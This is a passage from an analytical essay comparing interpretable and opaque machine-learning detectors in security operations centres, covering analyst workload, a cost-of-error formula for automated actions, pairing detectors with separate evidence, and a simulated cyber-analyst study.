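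London's argument from ignorance is weaker in security than in medicine because people designed computers, and an investigator with good logs can often trace step by step how an email attachment led to a stolen password. The logs may not show who was using the password or why, so some uncertainty remains.

Test results also go out of date faster in security than in medicine. A painkiller that worked in last year's trial will probably work this year, but malware authors change their programs to avoid detection. Readable detectors also lose accuracy over time, as Drebin did, so this is not a reason to prefer them. But a SOC that chooses by performance has to keep testing, with recent attacks and on its own network.

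Few SOCs have enough confirmed attacks to do this precisely. If one detector catches 90% of attacks and another catches 80%, a SOC testing them on separate sets of attacks would need roughly 200 attacks per detector to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Testing both on the same attacks usually requires fewer. Many SOCs would have to rely on staged attacks or vendors' figures, and Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa told the National Academies workshop that AI vendors were continuing a long tradition of not having useful product evaluations.

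The SOC also has to measure how many attacks the detector and the analysts stop together, which is the closest equivalent to measuring whether patients recover in a medical trial. At the same workshop, a data scientist from US Cyber Command said that attackers were more likely than defenders to use AI, largely because defenders didn't trust it. An accurate detector that analysts ignore would do badly in a test of the whole team. Explanations would improve the detector's result if they saved analysts time or helped them recognise an attack, but the SOC wouldn't have to require explanations for their own sake.

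### Pairing an opaque detector with separate evidence

Krasser suggests avoiding the choice by dividing the work. A SOC picks the detector that performs best, and a separate program gathers facts about each alert, such as the machine's owner, the programs that ran and the other machines that contacted the same address. The analyst then decides based on these facts, which for the payroll laptop would include the purchasing record.

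Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations doesn't apply to evidence of this kind, because a purchasing record doesn't describe how the detector works. The record can be wrong or irrelevant, but an analyst can check for that in the usual ways. The SOC could also replace the detector without teaching its analysts to read a new kind of explanation.

Krasser also mentioned a version in which the explanation describes the detecting model's intermediate states. That would be a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection fully applies to it.

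A separate program that gathers evidence can fail, for example by searching the wrong hour. Rudin warns of a similar problem with explanation models, since anyone who adds one has two models to troubleshoot. The evidence program may also present a one-sided case if it looks only for facts that support the detector's verdict. A fixed list of searches for each type of alert would reduce that risk, because the program would report the supplier record whether it counted for or against an attack.

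Attackers can also plant misleading evidence. The government workshop's longer report warns that this could lead defenders to blame the wrong party. It suggests that AI analysis for cyber defence may need a higher standard of independent verification than other intelligence work.

The arrangement helps least when the detector wrongly gives an attack a low score, because nobody sees the alert and the program never gathers evidence about it. A maintainer who later finds the missed attack will have plenty of evidence about what the intruder did but won't know why the score was low. To find out, the maintainer needs the debugging tools that Kambhampati had in mind, which may include feature attributions.

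### Letting the consequences set the limit

A SOC could also require more explainability for some decisions than for others. In CyberScoop's *The NSA is experimenting with machine learning concepts its workforce will trust*, Neal Ziring, a technical director at the US National Security Agency, said that explainability would matter most where AI recommends an action. On this view, an opaque model may rank alerts, but a system that can wipe a laptop or disconnect a hospital's equipment has to meet stricter requirements.

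The reasoning depends on the cost of mistakes. Let p be the chance that an alert is a real attack, H the harm that an action would prevent if it is, and C the harm the action would do if it isn't. The action is worth taking if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With 10 real alerts and 100 false ones, acting on every alert is justified only if the harm prevented by acting on a real one is more than ten times the harm done by acting on a false one. Blocking a web address for an hour might easily meet that condition, but closing the valves of a waterworks might not. Making an action reversible lowers the harm done by a mistake (C), so the SOC can act on weaker evidence.

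This formula doesn't include explainability. A detector whose alerts are real 9% of the time would wrongly wipe about ten laptops for each one it wiped correctly, even if everyone could read its rules. Before an irreversible action, the SOC needs better evidence and a person with the authority to refuse. A readable model is useful if it helps that person recognise a false alarm, but requiring one without requiring anyone's approval would achieve very little.

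The argument for readability is still good when actions are rare. The SOC normally estimates p from past alerts, but it has almost no record to use if a system has only twice recommended closing a valve. An engineer who can read the model might notice that it treats a routine maintenance command as a sign of attack. If the model weren't readable, the engineer would have to run many simulated cases to find the fault.

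The consequences are also hard to rank in advance, and not only for suppressed alerts. The government workshop's reports give an example in which leaving a dormant attacker alone may be less disruptive than removing it. Whether that is sensible depends on what the organisation needs its machines for that day, and the detector may have no data on that.

### The same day with two detectors

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the analysts' time. Suppose 10 attacks occur in a day. An interpretable detector catches 8 and an opaque one catches 9. Each also raises 100 false alarms, and the SOC has 660 minutes of analyst time.

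The interpretable detector produces 108 alerts and the opaque one 109. Assume that analysts review alerts in random order, recognise every attack they review, and can't carry work over to the next day. If a detector catches D attacks, raises F false alarms, and each alert takes m minutes, the expected number of attacks the analysts find is:

D × 660 / (m × (D + F)), or D if they have time to review every alert

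| Minutes per alert | Attacks found with the interpretable detector | Attacks found with the opaque detector |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for the interpretable detector, 10 for the opaque one | 8 | 5.4 |
| 10 for both | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 6 for both | 8 | 9 |

In the first row, analysts finish the interpretable detector's queue in 648 minutes but review only 66 of the opaque detector's 109 alerts. They therefore find more attacks with the interpretable detector, even though it is less accurate. Rudin would hope for this result, and London could accept it too, because it comes from measuring what the detector and the analysts achieve together.

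In the second row, the readable reasons save no time, and the opaque detector is slightly better. Sandia's trial suggests this could happen, because analysts can't save time with explanations they don't open. But a small saving is enough to make the interpretable detector better. If an opaque alert takes 10 minutes, the interpretable detector's alerts only need to take less than about 9.

The last row could describe an opaque detector with good separate evidence, if that evidence shortens the review to 6 minutes. The opaque detector then finds one more attack than the interpretable detector, which finds 8. It stays ahead as long as each alert takes less than about 6.8 minutes to review.

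Hiring more staff could also solve the problem. Reviewing all 109 opaque alerts at 10 minutes each would take 1,090 minutes, which is 442 minutes more than reviewing the interpretable detector's alerts at 6 minutes each. Finding a ninth attack would therefore take more than seven extra hours of paid work a day, which might be well worth the money for a bank but more than a school can afford.

The assumption that both detectors raise the same number of false alarms favours the interpretable one, because in some of the Android tests the better opaque model also raised about half as many. With 50 false alarms instead of 100, the opaque detector would produce 59 alerts, and analysts could review all of them in 590 minutes and find all 9 attacks. At 10 minutes per alert, the opaque detector would have to raise no more than about 65 false alarms to match the interpretable detector's 8 attacks.

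The assumption of random order matters just as much. Most SOCs rank their alerts, and if the ranking put all 9 attacks among the first 66 alerts, analysts would find them all even at 10 minutes per alert. A SOC with a long queue might therefore gain more from a better ranking than from readable explanations.

The example also assumes that quick reviews are as careful as slow ones. If the readable reasons led analysts to dismiss about a third of the 8 real attacks, the interpretable detector would lose its advantage in the first row.

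The comparison changes again if each detector automatically isolates a machine on every alert. Nobody would read an explanation first, so the opaque detector would isolate the machines involved in 9 attacks and the interpretable one those involved in 8. Both would also cut off 100 harmless machines. Readable reasons would save time only afterwards, when analysts decided which machines to reconnect. At 6 minutes per alert with the interpretable detector, they could check all the machines that day, but at 10 minutes with the opaque one, about 39 harmless machines would still be offline when the analysts' time ran out.

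If the action were wiping a machine instead of isolating it, faster checking afterwards would not reduce the harm. Either detector would have destroyed the data on 100 harmless machines, so the SOC would have to reject automatic wiping with both.

### An experiment with models of varying explainability

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory have developed a way to test such questions with people. *Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) describes a program that acts as a junior analyst while a person acts as the senior analyst. The program examines past incidents, infers which group was behind them and predicts what that group might do next.

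The person decides which weaknesses to repair in each of three simulated networks, which have 10 or 11 nodes each. There aren't enough working hours to repair them all, so the person has a reason to read the program's explanations. After each network, the simulator shows which nodes attackers have compromised. The paper reports no results with people and lists experiments with them as a next step. No follow-up with results appears to have been published, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether more explainable methods lead to better decisions.

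The paper does report how well five methods identified the attackers. Real incident reports were too sensitive to use, so Wang and colleagues generated their own from a public catalogue of attackers' habits. They recorded each attack as a list of 191 techniques, marking those used with a 1 and the rest with a 0. To imitate attackers who vary their techniques, they changed 38 of the 191 entries at random.

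| Method | Attack groups identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.5% |
| Support vector machine | 97.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.2% |
| Decision tree | 88.1% |
| Random forest | 48.3% |

These figures are weak evidence of how much performance a real SOC would lose by using readable models. A random forest usually does at least as well as a single decision tree, so the forest's score of 48.3% against the tree's 88.1% suggests a problem with the forest's settings. Naive Bayes assumes that, for a given group, each technique appears independently of the others. That is almost exactly true of data made by randomly changing a fixed list of habits, but real attackers tend to use certain techniques together.

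The paper states that nearest neighbours and the decision tree did best, but its results put naive Bayes and the support vector machine ahead of both. The researchers then developed explanations only for nearest neighbours and the decision tree. The tree's explanation was a path of techniques, with 11 in the printed example. Wang and colleagues considered such explanations accurate but too difficult for novices, and chose nearest neighbours, which shows the attack groups most similar to the incident and how close each one is.

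That choice reduced accuracy. Nearest neighbours got 6.8% of its answers wrong, compared with 1.5% for naive Bayes. The loss may have been unnecessary, because naive Bayes can also be readable. It gives each technique a weight for or against each group and adds up the weights, much as Drebin does, so the program could have shown the few techniques that counted most.
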